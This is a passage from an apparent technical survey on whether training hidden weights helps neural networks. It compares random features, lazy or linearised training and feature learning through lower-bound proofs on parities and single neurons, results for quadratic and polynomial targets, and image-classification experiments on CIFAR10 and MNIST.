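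Later in the exchange, Mingard suggested that the hidden neurons of infinitely wide sampled networks might still change, even if the distribution over functions did not. Interstice then found a paper showing that, in this limit, the weights in every layer but the last have the same posterior distribution as prior distribution. Mingard maintained that in narrow networks, random sampling would also have to find unusual hidden layers, because ordinary ones could not fit the data. Göring, Mingard and colleagues later developed a theory of how the hidden representations of two-layer networks adapt within the Bayesian posterior, in *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025). Sampling is therefore compatible with feature learning, although the infinite-width approximation behind Mingard's earlier evidence leaves feature learning out.

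Interstice also objected that networks can fit the same data in different ways without sharing an inductive bias. We can widen a network until training its last layer is enough, redraw all the weights of a narrow network until it fits, or train the narrow network by SGD. A wide network with frozen features would recognise cars by adding up a huge number of random features, while SGD might build a few neurons that detect cars. Interstice expected the wide network to generalise worse, but admitted that this was partly conjecture. Mingard agreed that the biases would not be exactly the same, and said his own view would remain a conjecture until someone could compare sampled and trained networks of finite width.

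He also appealed to a theoretical result that gradient descent with very small steps and added random noise eventually samples weights from a known distribution. This is similar to random sampling, except that it favours weights with low training loss. Interstice answered that ordinary training uses larger steps and lacks this kind of noise. Peleg and Hein later made the finite-width comparison that Mingard had asked for, though only on very small data sets. SGD did not behave like a sampler in their experiments, so the main premise of the argument that trained features cannot improve generalisation does not hold on those tasks.

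## What can a network learn by training its hidden weights that it cannot learn with them frozen?

Training the hidden weights lets a network concentrate its neurons on the few inputs, or combinations of inputs, that determine the label. Frozen features are drawn without reference to the labels, so the same features have to serve every possible target. For some families of targets, learning them this way takes an enormous number of features or examples. Proofs of such limits can concern approximation (whether any output weights would give a good fit), samples (how many examples a method needs) or computation (how many steps it takes). A network that avoids one of these limits may still be subject to the others.

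### Parities: a short proof

Suppose each input is a list of $d$ independent bits, each −1 or 1 with equal probability. For a set $S$ of $k$ positions, the parity $\chi_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i$ is 1 if an even number of the chosen bits are −1, and −1 otherwise. There are $\binom dk$ such functions. The product of two different parities $\chi_S$ and $\chi_T$ is the parity of the bits in only one of the two sets, which averages to zero, so the parities are uncorrelated. Each has mean square 1.

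Now take any $p$ fixed features. Let $u_1,\dots,u_q$, with $q\le p$, be uncorrelated functions of mean square 1 that have the same linear combinations as the features. The best combination captures a share $\sum_j\mathbb{E}[u_j\chi_S]^2$ of the parity $\chi_S$. Adding up these shares over all parities gives

$$\sum_S\sum_{j}\mathbb{E}[u_j\chi_S]^2=\sum_{j}\sum_S\mathbb{E}[u_j\chi_S]^2\le\sum_{j}\mathbb{E}[u_j^2]=q\le p.$$

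The first inequality holds because the squared components of a function along uncorrelated directions sum to at most its mean square. So on average, $p$ features capture at most a fraction $p/\binom dk$ of a parity.

With $d=100$ and $k=3$ there are 161,700 parities, so 10,000 features capture at most 6.2% of each on average across the parities. More data or better output weights cannot overcome this limit, because it restricts what the features can approximate. It applies both to the outputs of a deep random network and to the features of a linearised model. If the feature distribution is symmetric across input positions, as it is with the usual random weights, the expected share is the same for every three-bit parity, and so is at most 6.2% for each.

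Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, traces the argument to work by Barron in 1993 and uses it to derive a lower bound on the number of examples. A kernel method with $n$ examples returns a combination of the $n$ functions $k(x,x_i)$, which do not depend on the labels. The argument therefore applies with $n$ in place of $p$, so a squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on every parity requires at least $(1-\varepsilon)\binom dk$ examples. For parities of three bits out of 100 and an error of 10%, that is 145,530 examples, even for an infinitely wide network. The bound still holds if the method chooses its own inputs $x_i$ before seeing any labels.

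If we can choose the hidden weights, three neurons are enough. With $s=x_1+x_2+x_3$, the parity of the first three bits is

$$\max(s+3,0)-2\max(s+1,0)+2\max(s-1,0)-1.$$

Very few examples are also enough to identify the parity. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so after 27 examples the expected number left is about 0.001.

The proof bounds squared error, but a classifier only has to get the sign right, and sign errors are much harder to analyse. In *Approximate is Good Enough*, Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) point out that proving a similarly strong bound on the misclassification rate by the same technique would settle a long-standing question in the theory of circuits.

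### What training costs on the same task

Checking all the candidate parities takes about $d^k$ operations, and gradient descent cannot avoid this kind of scaling. A guess that contains two of the three correct bits is as uncorrelated with the labels as one that contains none, so getting some of the bits right gives gradient descent no signal. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) cite a lower bound for labels with a constant level of noise. Gradient descent on any architecture then needs a number of computational steps that grows as a power of $d$, with an exponent proportional to $k$.

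Training can come close to this limit with very few neurons. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network, some with only one hidden neuron, on parities of two to four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable learning rate, every kind of network solved every problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. The error usually stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

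The sudden drop looks like the result of a lucky random search, but a random search would sometimes succeed early, and in a million runs none did. The gradient contains information about the relevant bits from the start. Consider one ReLU neuron whose weights are all 1, trained to correlate with the label. The average gradient for weight $i$ has size

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\chi_S(x)\,x_i\,\mathbf 1[\textstyle\sum_l x_l\ge0]\big]\Big|.$$

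Multiplying the parity by $x_i$ gives a parity of $k-1$ bits if bit $i$ belongs to $S$, and of $k+1$ bits otherwise. The condition $\sum_l x_l\ge0$ correlates more strongly with the smaller parity. For a two-bit parity among 101 bits, the gradient is about 0.040 for each of the two relevant weights and 0.0004 for each of the others.

A batch of 5,000 examples gives these gradients to within about 0.01, which is accurate enough to identify the two relevant bits. But by Hsu's bound, a kernel method needs at least 4,545 examples to reach 10% error on such parities, so the gradient step does not save examples here.

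The main theorem of Barak and colleagues also proves an advantage in the number of neurons but not in the number of examples. It covers parities of an even number of bits and networks with roughly $2^k$ hidden neurons, regardless of $d$, but each training step uses a batch of more than $d^k$ examples. In experiments, networks trained with weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) learned from far fewer than $d^k$ examples. Some of them fitted the training set long before their test error fell.

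### Approximating a single neuron

In 2019 Yehudai and Shamir, in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, proved a limit on approximation for a much simpler-looking target, a single ReLU neuron. Their inputs are normally distributed in $d>40$ dimensions. The target is $\max(w^*\cdot x+b^*,0)$, where the weights $w^*$ have length $d^2$. The $r$ features can be almost any functions, including deep random networks, as long as their choice does not depend on the target. For a suitable offset $b^*$, with high probability, a mean squared error of at most 1/50 requires

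$$r\cdot\max_i|u_i|\ \ge\ \frac{e^{cd}}{48d^2},$$

where $u_i$ are the output weights and $c$ is a positive constant. Either the number of features or the largest output weight must be exponential in $d$. If the features are functions of random projections of the input, the result holds for every direction of $w^*$, and for arbitrary features it holds for at least one. Earlier work had shown that gradient methods can learn such a target by training a single neuron.

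The proof uses a wave $\psi(w\cdot x)$ that oscillates rapidly along a direction $w$. If we draw $w$ at random, the wave is almost uncorrelated with any fixed function, so a modest combination of fixed features cannot approximate it. But the wave is a sum of about $6d^2$ ReLU neurons with coefficients of at most 2. If the features could approximate each neuron well, they could also approximate the wave, so at least one neuron must be hard to approximate.

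Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the condition on the output weights was unnecessary. Kamath and colleagues confirmed this a year later, so the number of features must be exponential regardless of the output weights.

The error this theorem permits is extremely small compared with the size of the target. Dividing everything by $d^2$ turns the target into a neuron with weights of length 1 and the permitted error into $1/(50d^4)$, which is $2\times10^{-10}$ in 100 dimensions. The theorem therefore does not show that random features are bad at roughly approximating an ordinary neuron.

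In fact they can do so with a number of features that is polynomial in $d$. Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, consider inputs spread evenly over the cube $[-1,1]^d$ and functions that change by at most $L$ per unit of distance. To approximate every such function with a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$, the necessary number of random ReLU neurons is the exponential of a constant times

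$$\min\left\{\frac{L^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\Big(\frac{d\,\varepsilon^2}{L^2}+2\Big),\ \ d\,\log\Big(\frac{L^2}{\varepsilon^2d}+2\Big)\right\}.$$

The upper and lower bounds differ only in the constant. If $L/\varepsilon$ stays fixed as $d$ grows, the number of neurons is polynomial in $d$, and if $L/\varepsilon$ grows at least as fast as $\sqrt d$, it is exponential. A polynomial number can still be large, because the power of $d$ is proportional to $L^2/\varepsilon^2$, which is 100 for $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

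### Separating two classes

Classification can be easier, because the network only has to put the two classes on opposite sides of a threshold. Liu and Yang (November 2026) proved in *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* that two frozen random layers are often enough for this. Their theorem requires each class to be a union of finitely many convex pieces, with a gap between any two pieces from different classes. The directions from points in one of those two pieces to points in the other must also not include two exactly opposite ones, even in the limit. If the layers are wide enough, then with high probability some output weights separate the classes completely, with a positive margin.

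The theorem covers whole classes, even infinite ones, not only a finite training set. The required widths grow at most linearly with the dimension of the space spanned by the differences between pieces, but they can grow exponentially with other quantities, such as the number of pieces in one of the classes. The theorem shows only that suitable output weights exist, not how many examples are needed to find them.

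The condition on directions is necessary. An example uses three strips in the plane that start at $x_1=0$ and extend forever to the right. The middle strip, where $x_2$ is between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, is one class. The two outer strips, where $x_2$ is between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1, form the other. Two neurons with chosen weights separate the classes, because $\max(x_2,0)+\max(-x_2,0)=|x_2|$ is at most $\tfrac12$ in the middle strip and at least 1 in the outer ones.

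Liu and Yang show that a random ReLU network of any finite width and depth fails here with probability one. The random hidden weights on $x_1$ are all nonzero, so far enough to the right, every first-layer neuron is either on across all three strips or off across all of them. The same is true in later layers. Any combination of the neurons is then a linear function plus a constant, which cannot separate the middle strip from both outer ones.

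### Quadratic targets: frozen, linearised and trained

The results so far compare frozen features with the best possible hidden weights. In *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (2019), Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues calculated what training achieves. They considered normally distributed inputs in $d$ dimensions, a quadratic activation, and a target equal to a quadratic function $x^\top Bx$ plus a constant. They assumed unlimited data, so their results concern how well the network can approximate the target and whether training finds the best approximation.

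Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the eigenvalues of $B$, which measure how strongly the target curves along each of its principal directions. Let $\rho=m/d$ be the number of neurons per input dimension, and let

$$t=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{d\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

which is 1 if the target curves equally in all directions. As $m$ and $d$ grow, the share of the target that remains unlearned approaches

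| Model | Share unlearned |
|---|---|
| Frozen | $1-\dfrac{\rho\,t}{1+\rho}$ |
| Linearised (hidden weights only) | $(1-\rho)^2+\rho(1-\rho)\,t$ if $\rho<1$, otherwise 0 |
| Trained | $1-\dfrac{\lambda_1^2+\dots+\lambda_m^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$ if $m<d$, otherwise 0 |

The formula for trained networks assumes that no eigenvalue is negative and that all the output weights are fixed at 1. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent reaches the value the formula gives if its steps are small enough and it runs for long enough.

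In their experiments, the inputs had 450 dimensions and the eigenvalues came from an exponential distribution, which makes $t$ about $\tfrac12$. The formulas, which matched the experiments closely, then give these unlearned shares:

| Neurons per dimension | Frozen | Frozen, ideal distribution | Linearised | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
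| 1 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

With 0.1 neurons per dimension, the trained network has 45 neurons. Training turns them towards the 45 directions in which the target curves most, which account for 60% of the target. The linearised model can fit the target only within the 45-dimensional space spanned by its random initial weights. The frozen model cannot fit the target even within that space, because each neuron contributes one fixed quadratic function.

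The column for the ideal distribution describes frozen neurons whose random weights have a covariance proportional to $B$. With ten neurons per dimension, this covariance reduces the unlearned share from 0.55 to 0.05, so most of the frozen model's error at that width comes from drawing the weights without regard to the target. But choosing the ideal distribution requires knowing $B$.

With one neuron per dimension, the linearised model has 202,500 trained weights and the frozen one has 450, so comparing them by number of neurons favours the linearised model. The trained network's advantage over the linearised model disappears at that width. Ghorbani and colleagues expect it to persist at larger widths for cubic and higher-degree targets, which a linearised model cannot learn with so few neurons.

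### How one gradient step finds the relevant directions

The proof for quadratic targets says where training ends but not how quickly the hidden weights find the right directions. In simple cases a single large step is enough. If the network's initial output is close to zero, gradient descent on the squared error moves the hidden weights of neuron $j$ in the direction

$$a_j\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x_i)\,x_i\ \approx\ a_j\,\mu\,\hat\beta,\qquad \hat\beta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_i,$$

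where $\mu$ is the average slope of the activation. All the neurons move along the same line $\hat\beta$, some forwards and some backwards depending on their output weights $a_j$. For normally distributed inputs, $\hat\beta$ is an estimate of the linear part of the target.

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, make this approximation precise when the numbers of examples, neurons and input dimensions grow in proportion. They take one gradient step on the hidden weights, then freeze them and fit the output weights to fresh data by ridge regression. The targets, $g(\beta\cdot x)$, depend on the input only along the direction $\beta$. Without the gradient step, neither the random-feature model nor the linearised one can do better than the best linear function with so few examples.

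The result depends on the size of the step:

- If each neuron moves by about $1/\sqrt m$, as in lazy training, the features improve, but the model still cannot do better than the best linear function.
- If the learning rate is about $\sqrt m$ times larger, each neuron moves by an amount comparable to the length of its initial weights. For some functions $g$, the model then does better than any linear function.

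After the larger step, each neuron responds strongly to the single number $\hat\beta\cdot x$, and different neurons respond to it with different slopes. The output weights can combine these responses into a curve that approximates $g$.

*Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) studies targets that are polynomials of degree $p$ in $d$ dimensions but depend on only $r$ directions. The best linear fit is first subtracted from the labels, so that the gradient reflects the target's curvature rather than its linear part. For a neuron with initial weights $w$, the average gradient is then approximately proportional to $Hw$, where $H$ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the target.

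Take the target $x_1^4+x_2^4$ in 100 dimensions. The average second derivative is 12 along each of the first two coordinates and 0 along the others, so

$$H\,(w_1,w_2,w_3,\dots,w_{100})=(12w_1,\,12w_2,\,0,\dots,0).$$

Damian and colleagues choose the weight decay so that it cancels the initial weights during this step, leaving only the gradient. Apart from sampling error, every neuron then depends only on $x_1$ and $x_2$. The remaining task is to fit a polynomial in two variables, for which a small network is enough.

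Ignoring constants and logarithms, the procedure takes $d^2r+dr^p$ examples, compared with $d^p$ for a kernel method. For $d=100$, $r=2$ and $p=4$, that is about 21,600 instead of 100 million. Unlike the theorem on parities, this one proves an advantage in the number of examples needed. We can also reuse the learned features by keeping the hidden weights and refitting the output weights. A new polynomial of the same degree in the same directions then takes only about $r^p$ examples, however large $d$ is.

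The theorem requires that $H$ reveals all $r$ relevant directions. The function $x_1^3-3x_1$, which is difficult for random features despite its short formula, does not satisfy this condition. Its first and second derivatives, $3x_1^2-3$ and $6x_1$, both average to zero, so the first gradient step gives almost no information about the relevant direction. Damian and colleagues prove a lower bound for certain polynomials of this type that depend on a single direction. By a heuristic argument, the bound implies that gradient descent needs at least about $d^{p/2}$ examples if the network's size and the number of steps are polynomial in $d$. This is the square root of the number kernels need, so training may still have an advantage, but it requires many examples when $p$ is large.

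### An advantage for every input distribution

All the comparisons with trained networks so far assume a particular input distribution, such as uniform bits or normally distributed numbers. In 2026 Feldman and colleagues asked whether the advantage of training the hidden weights disappears if a network has to learn from any distribution. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, answered in October that it does not.

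Each input consists of $m$ blocks of $m^2$ bits. Each target checks one condition per block, which requires certain bits to be 1 and certain others to be 0, and outputs 1 if at least one block meets its condition. If every target in this family can be written as the sign of some combination of features from a fixed list, on every input, then the list must contain at least $2^{cm}$ features, for some constant $c>0$. This bound does not rely on unproved assumptions about what computers can do efficiently. It follows from earlier work on the geometry of sign patterns, and Patel had used it in 2026 to show a similar advantage for a specialised algorithm that is not a neural network.

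Barzilai's network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Training takes one gradient step on the hidden weights, using only the sign of each gradient, and then trains the output weights by stochastic gradient descent. For any input distribution, the expected error is at most $\varepsilon$ after a total number of operations of at most

$$\exp\!\big(O(m^{2/3}\log^2(m/\varepsilon))\big).$$

This is subexponential in $m$, so for large $m$ it is far below the number of features that a fixed list needs.

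The step on the hidden weights makes some neurons count violations of a condition. Suppose a block has four bits and its condition is that the first bit is 1 and the second is 0. The examples 1011 and 1000 both meet it. In these examples the first bit is never 0 and the second is never 1, while the third and fourth bits take both values. If a neuron is active only on these two examples, the step raises its weights for every bit setting that occurs in them and leaves the others unchanged. Apart from a constant and small random terms, the neuron's input is then minus the number of settings in a block that never occurred in the examples. That number is 0 for the new block 1001, which meets the condition, and 2 for 0110, which violates both parts of it.

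Random noise in the neurons' offsets during the step determines which examples activate each neuron. Only a tiny fraction of neurons respond to a useful set of examples, so the network has to be very wide. The exponent in $m^{2/3}$ comes from the proof's best trade-off between this width and the number of neurons that the output layer needs to turn counts into yes-or-no answers.

The result settles a question of principle, but the advantage appears only at enormous sizes. If all the unknown constants were 1 and $\varepsilon$ were 0.1, the bound on training time would fall below $2^m$ only for $m$ above about 300 million. The architecture also encodes information about the task, because each hidden neuron receives input from only one block.

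Another limitation is that the fixed features must represent every target exactly, whereas the network may make errors on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. Kamath and colleagues had shown that exact representation can require exponentially more features than approximation. For a related family of functions on $n$ bits, exact representation takes at least $2^{c'n^{1/4}}$ features, where $c'$ is a positive constant. But about $n^4/\varepsilon$ random features can approximate every function in the family under any input distribution, although they need extremely large weights. Barzilai's lower bound therefore rules out small exact feature maps, but a modest number of random features could still approximate the same targets.

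### Training only some of the neurons

Between freezing all the hidden neurons and training all of them, we can train a proportion $P$ and freeze the rest. He, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks*, published a bound in October 2026 on how the approximation error depends on $P$. For two-layer networks of width $m$, the squared error is, up to a logarithmic factor, at most of order

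$$\left[m\left(\frac{P}{\kappa_1}+\frac{1-P}{\kappa_0}\right)\right]^{-\alpha}.$$

The constants $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_0$ measure how badly the trained and frozen neurons, respectively, match the target functions. The expression in square brackets acts as an effective width, in which each trained neuron counts as $\kappa_0/\kappa_1$ frozen ones.

He and colleagues calculate the constants for ReLU neurons on a sphere in five dimensions. There $\alpha=7/4$ and $\kappa_1=1$, while $\kappa_0$ is about $6.8\,\tau$, where $\tau\ge1$ is the scale of the random initialisation. With $\tau=10$, a trained neuron is worth about 68 frozen ones, and the bound depends on $P$ as follows:

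| Share of hidden neurons trained | Bound, relative to full training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 |
| 4.1% | 160 |
| 10% | 45 |
| 50% | 3.3 |
| 100% | 1 |

Training 4.1% of the neurons thus achieves 90% of the total reduction in the bound, from 1,600 to 160. But the bound is still 160 times as large as for a fully trained network, so the remaining 10% matters greatly if we need high accuracy. The 4.1% also depends on a poorly chosen initialisation. With $\tau=1$, a trained neuron is equivalent to only about seven frozen ones, and by the same formula we must train about 38% of the neurons to get 90% of the reduction.

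These figures are for an upper bound on the approximation error, so the actual error may be smaller. The analysis also draws the "trained" neurons from an ideal distribution instead of following gradient descent, so it assumes that training can find good hidden weights.

He and colleagues found a similar pattern in the training error of networks with up to 15 layers. In most cases, training a small share of the neurons achieved a substantial part of the improvement, and training more helped less and less. Adding frozen neurons also lowered the training error when the number of trained neurons in each layer was held fixed.

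## How well do frozen and lazy networks match trained ones in experiments?

The theorems in the previous section concern artificial targets. On real images, the benefit of training the hidden weights depends on the architecture and the amount of data. Convolutional networks benefit much from it when there are many training images, while fully connected networks often predict better with lazy training.

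### The first tests on images

In 2019 Chizat and colleagues trained VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR10 with its output multiplied by a factor $\alpha$ between 1 and 10 million. They subtracted the network's initial function, so the output always started at zero. As $\alpha$ grew and training became lazier, test accuracy fell substantially and then levelled off.

They then tried to improve lazy training by using wider networks: a VGG-11 widened eightfold and a ResNet (a network with residual connections) widened sevenfold. With $\alpha$ set to ten million, the ReLU neurons were active for the same images before and after training, which indicates that the networks behaved like their linearised models. The table compares these lazily trained networks with the same architectures under normal training and with two earlier methods that learn no features.

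| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Hand-designed features | Not reported | 82.3% |
| Random features | Not reported | 84.2% |
| Wide VGG-11, normal training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide ResNet, normal training | 99.4% | 91.0% |

Chizat and colleagues concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on difficult tasks. But the random features did surprisingly well, beating the linearised networks by more than 20 percentage points even without data augmentation.

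### Why the linearised networks did so badly

The linearised networks had far more weights than training examples but still failed to fit the training data, misclassifying about 40% of the training images. Their low test accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well an exact lazy fit would generalise.

The cause was slow training. Gradient descent learns components with small eigenvalues slowly, and larger steps cannot make up for this because the largest eigenvalue limits the step size. Chizat and colleagues measured the 5,000 eigenvalues of VGG-11's tangent kernel on 500 images with ten outputs each. The ten largest were about ten times as large as the next, and the rest fell roughly in proportion to $1/i$, which would make the smallest thousands of times smaller than the largest. Images made of random pixels gave similar eigenvalues, so the problem came from the architecture, not the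 photographs.

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, found the same problem in a convolutional network that averages its last hidden layer over all positions in the image. After more than ten million training steps, the linearised version still classified less than 90% of the training images correctly, and its test accuracy was about 70%. Earlier researchers had reached 77.6% with the infinitely wide version by solving the kernel equations directly instead of in small steps.

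With an exact solution, accuracy depends on the design of the features. The table shows Lee and colleagues' best results on CIFAR10 for three types of infinitely wide network, using slightly altered copies of the training images as extra data.

| Architecture | Tangent kernel | Random-feature kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 61.5% | 62.4% |
| Convolutional, without averaging over positions | 70.5% | 73.2% |
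| Convolutional, with averaging over positions | 83.7% | 84.8% |

Convolution and averaging raise the accuracy of a fixed kernel by 22 points without training any hidden weights. Whitening, a preprocessing step that rescales the images so that they vary more equally in different directions, also helps. A carefully tuned amount of it raised the accuracy of the tangent kernel with averaging from 77.6% to 83.2%. The 84.2% accuracy of the random features is therefore about what a well-designed fixed kernel can achieve, and it is close to the 83% that Zhang and colleagues got from random convolutional filters. The normally trained ResNet was about 6 or 7 points more accurate than these methods, but 34 points more accurate than its own linearised version.

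The random-feature kernel also did slightly better than the tangent kernel for every architecture in the table, and it needs about half the memory and computation. The extra features that a linearised model gets from its hidden weights therefore do not explain why trained convolutional networks do better on images. Their advantage must come from something the initial kernel leaves out, such as changes to the features during training.

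### Tasks with a known structure

In artificial tasks, we know which features a network should learn. Chizat and colleagues generated labels from a "teacher" network with three hidden neurons and 100 inputs, and trained a "student" network with 50 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples. The student generalised well when its initial weights were small. Its test error grew with the size of those weights until it reached the error of the linearised model. Lazy students still generalised poorly when training was stopped at the best moment, so overfitting late in training was not the cause.

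In two dimensions, hidden weights that started small turned towards the directions of the teacher's three neurons. Those that started large fitted the training data through tiny movements in many directions, without ever aligning with the teacher's neurons.

Widening the student also affected the test error differently under the two standard scalings. As neurons were added, the error became large with the factor $1/\sqrt m$, which makes wide networks lazy, but stayed close to zero with the factor $1/m$.

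Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, tested whether networks can extend a rule to a region of inputs left out of training. Each input consisted of two angles, given by their sines and cosines. The label was 1 if exactly one of the angles lay in the first half of its circle. Networks with small initial weights classified points in the left-out region correctly, while lazy networks, which had large initial weights, did not. The networks with small initial weights had learned to ignore the cosines, which are irrelevant if the first half of each circle runs from 0° to 180°. The lazy networks still mixed all four values at random.

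These tasks favour feature learning by design, because a few directions determine the label. Real images may or may not have a similar structure.

### When lazy training does as well or better

In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020) compared feature and lazy training on several image datasets. They varied the output scale over 11 orders of magnitude and used 10,000 training images, with the classes split into two groups.

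| Network | Data | Better regime |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, handwritten letters, CIFAR10 | Lazy |
| Fully connected | MNIST, with each image reduced to ten numbers | Feature learning, slightly |
| Convolutional | CIFAR10 | Feature learning |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | Neither; an intermediate scale did best |

Lee and colleagues also found that kernels beat fully connected networks on CIFAR10. Much of that difference came from the random initial weights, since averaging the predictions of several trained networks closed the gap. But in Geiger and colleagues' experiments on Fashion-MNIST, lazy networks still did better after averaging, so random variation cannot be the only reason.

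*Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation. Feature learning tends to produce a sparse network, in which only a limited number of neurons contribute to the output. This helps if the target depends on a few directions but hurts if the target is smooth in every direction.

If ReLU neurons without offsets have equal weights and point evenly in all directions, their sum is exactly constant on a circle. With only four neurons, pointing up, down, left and right, the sum at angle $\varphi$ is $|\cos\varphi|+|\sin\varphi|$, which varies between 1 and 1.41. With eight evenly spaced neurons it still varies by about 8%. A sparse network therefore leaves bumps when it fits a constant function, while a lazy network can use its whole spread of random neurons to smooth them out.

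Petrini and colleagues worked out how much this matters for random targets on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. The test error falls as $n^{-\beta}$ with the number of examples $n$, and

$$\beta=\frac{\min\{A,\,2\nu\}}{d-1},\qquad A=\begin{cases}2d+4&\text{frozen hidden weights}\\2d&\text{tangent kernel}\\d+2&\text{feature learning.}\end{cases}$$

A larger $\nu$ means a smoother target. For rough targets, $2\nu$ is the smaller number, so all three methods improve at the same rate. For very smooth targets in three dimensions, ten times as much data divides the error by 100,000 with frozen hidden weights, by 1,000 with the tangent kernel and by about 316 with feature learning. The derivation is not fully rigorous, but it agrees with the paper's numerical experiments.

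Image classes have a kind of smoothness, in that slightly bending or stretching a photograph seldom changes what it shows. Petrini and colleagues found that the outputs of fully connected networks change less under such deformations after lazy training than after feature learning. They consider this a plausible reason why lazy training is more accurate, since earlier work had linked insensitivity to deformations with low test error.

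Convolutional networks are different partly because lazy training makes no use of some of their structure. Weight sharing means that shifting the image shifts a convolutional layer's responses. In an infinitely wide network that does not average over positions, weight sharing has no effect on the output. When Lee and colleagues shifted the test images, a wide convolutional network without averaging lost accuracy as quickly as a fully connected one, whereas a narrow one trained with weight decay was much more robust. Combining weight decay with early stopping raised the accuracy of such networks by 10 to 15 points, to above that of the kernels.

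### The gap grows with the amount of data

Comparing methods at a single training-set size can be misleading, because the one that does better with 10,000 examples may do worse with a million. In later work on MNIST with a convolutional network, Geiger's group found that test error fell with training-set size $n$ as $n^{-1/3}$ in the lazy regime and as $n^{-1/2}$ with feature learning. Halving the error therefore took eight times as much data in the lazy regime and four times as much with feature learning.

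Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured these exponents on a larger data set of synthetic images, where a convolutional network had to distinguish dogs from horses. They compared the network with its linearised version and its infinite-width tangent kernel. All three had the same training method and infinite-width limit.

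| Learner | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Linearised network | 0.185 | 42 times as much |
| Infinitely wide tangent kernel | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |

Changing the width from 64 channels to 16 or 1,024 lowered the network's exponent only to about 0.28. Changes to the learning rate, batch size and stopping rule gave exponents between 0.26 and 0.33, all above the kernel's.

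Since the network and the kernel become identical at infinite width, a network that outperforms its kernel must eventually get worse as it widens. With 4,000 training images, Vyas and colleagues found that the network's test error first fell with width and then rose towards the kernel's. The effect was stronger on photographs of house numbers, where they could train much wider networks. The argument does not apply to scalings that preserve feature learning as the width grows.

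The experiments also show that learned features account for part of the improvement. Vyas and colleagues trained networks on between 1,000 and about a million images, computed the tangent kernel of each trained network, and used each kernel to fit 500 images. Kernels from networks trained on more images did better. The kernel also kept improving through most of training, so feature learning is not just a brief early phase followed by ordinary kernel regression. When they took the kernel after training on a fixed number of images, its error still fell more slowly with new data than the network's did.

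The number of training examples at which a trained network and its tangent kernel begin to perform differently depends on the task. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, found that a wide ResNet and its tangent kernel had similar learning curves on CIFAR10 up to about 10,000 examples. On "staircase" functions, a fully connected network began to outperform its kernel after about 1,000 examples, and its error soon became orders of magnitude lower.

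A simple staircase function is $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$, where each $x_i$ is −1 or 1. The first term gives gradient descent a signal about $x_1$ alone. Once some neurons respond to $x_1$, the second term gives them a signal about $x_2$, and the third term then does the same for $x_3$. A plain parity such as $x_1x_2x_3$ has no intermediate steps. A fixed kernel cannot use the staircase's intermediate steps because its features do not change after it learns the first term.

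The initial tangent kernel is still informative about trained networks, even where it predicts their accuracy badly. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) reports that the kernel's alignment with a task's labels is a good guide to which tasks are harder for deep networks to learn.

### More feature learning is not always better

If trained networks do better because their features change, we might expect a larger change to bring a larger benefit. Göring and colleagues tested this by measuring the usefulness and the strength of feature learning separately. They measured usefulness by how much lower the network's test error is than its tangent kernel's, and strength by how much some internal quantity changes, such as the dissimilarity between the tangent kernels before and after training.

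One experiment compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on shuffled ones. Features learned from shuffled labels cannot help with new examples, so a measure of how useful the learned features are should distinguish the two cases. For a convolutional network on CIFAR10, the change in the tangent kernel did not distinguish them. On staircase functions, true labels produced a larger change than shuffled ones once there were about 3,000 examples, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference while hardly changing the test error. A measure based on the last hidden layer did not distinguish true labels from shuffled ones either. A network can thus change its features greatly while it memorises noise, or generalise well with little change because its initial features already suit the task.

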